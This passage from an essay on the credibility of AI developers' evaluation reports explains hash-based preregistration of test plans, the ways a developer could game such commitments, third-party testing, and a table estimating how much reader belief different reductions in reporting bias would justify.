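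Such a fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters whether the file is a single word or a whole model. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same string as the first.

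A developer can use a hash to fix a plan without revealing it:

1. It writes the plan, including the prompts, the scoring rules and the result it expects, and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole document and publishes it somewhere that records the date and that the developer doesn't control.
3. It runs the experiment.
4. It publishes the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that nothing has changed.

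The random number stops readers from confirming a guess about the contents. If the document contained only the words "below 5%", they could hash a few likely predictions and see which one matched.

A cryptographic commitment, which fixes a plan without revealing it, would suit developers that have good reasons not to publish their plans early. Public test questions may end up in a model's training data, and some tests of dangerous abilities use prompts that nobody should publish. For those tests, the developer could reveal the plan only to an auditor.

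A commitment proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that the developer hadn't already run the experiment. A developer could also publish hashes of 20 different predictions and later open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the registry could number each developer's commitments, set a deadline for opening all of them, and count any left unopened as failures.

The best protection against private rehearsals is a test created after the developer has committed itself. The developer would first fix the model version and publish its prediction. An outside body would then write or draw the questions, watch the developer run the model on them, and grade the answers with its own software. The developer could still practise on similar questions, but it could not know the result in advance. First Proof's second round worked in a similar way, but only on systems built from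 public models.

This arrangement would go beyond preregistration because the outside body would do part of the experiment, so it could catch errors that a plan alone would not reveal. The outside body would not need the weights, so a developer that refuses to share them could still agree to the arrangement.

### How much belief a plan adds

The discount formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much preregistration helps. Suppose a developer's source bias, u, is 0.3, with 0.2 from selective reporting and 0.1 from faults in the test and the grading. With the same test and 20% prior as before, a favourable report raises a reader's belief to 39%. If preregistration removes all of the selective reporting, u falls to 0.1 and the same report raises belief to 59%.

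| What the safeguards remove | Remaining u | Belief after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the developer had already seen the answer | 0.3 | 39% |
| Half of the selective reporting | 0.2 | 47% |
| All of the selective reporting | 0.1 | 59% |
| All of it, and half of the other faults | 0.05 | 68% |
| All bias | 0 | 80% |

A gain of 20 percentage points is large for so little effort, and it moves the claim from probably false to probably true. The probability is still 21 points below the 80% that an unbiased report would justify. To close that gap, someone has to look for faults in the test itself, using the transcripts, the grading program or the model.

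The 59% is also close to the best a plan could do under these assumptions. The psychology studies with plans had about as many positive results as those without, and most of the medical trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had departed from their plans without declaring it. If a developer registers a plan but lets nobody verify when it first ran the test, a figure between 39% and 59% seems more realistic. And if selective reporting made up a third of the bias, removing all of it would raise belief to only 47%.

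Few developers could claim that preregistration is too risky, because they can publish a hash of the plan, which reveals neither the plan nor the model. Publishing weights may help competitors or criminals, and publishing a detailed plan may also reveal something sensitive. A developer that won't publish even a hash has a much weaker excuse than one that keeps its weights private, and readers can reasonably raise their estimate of u.
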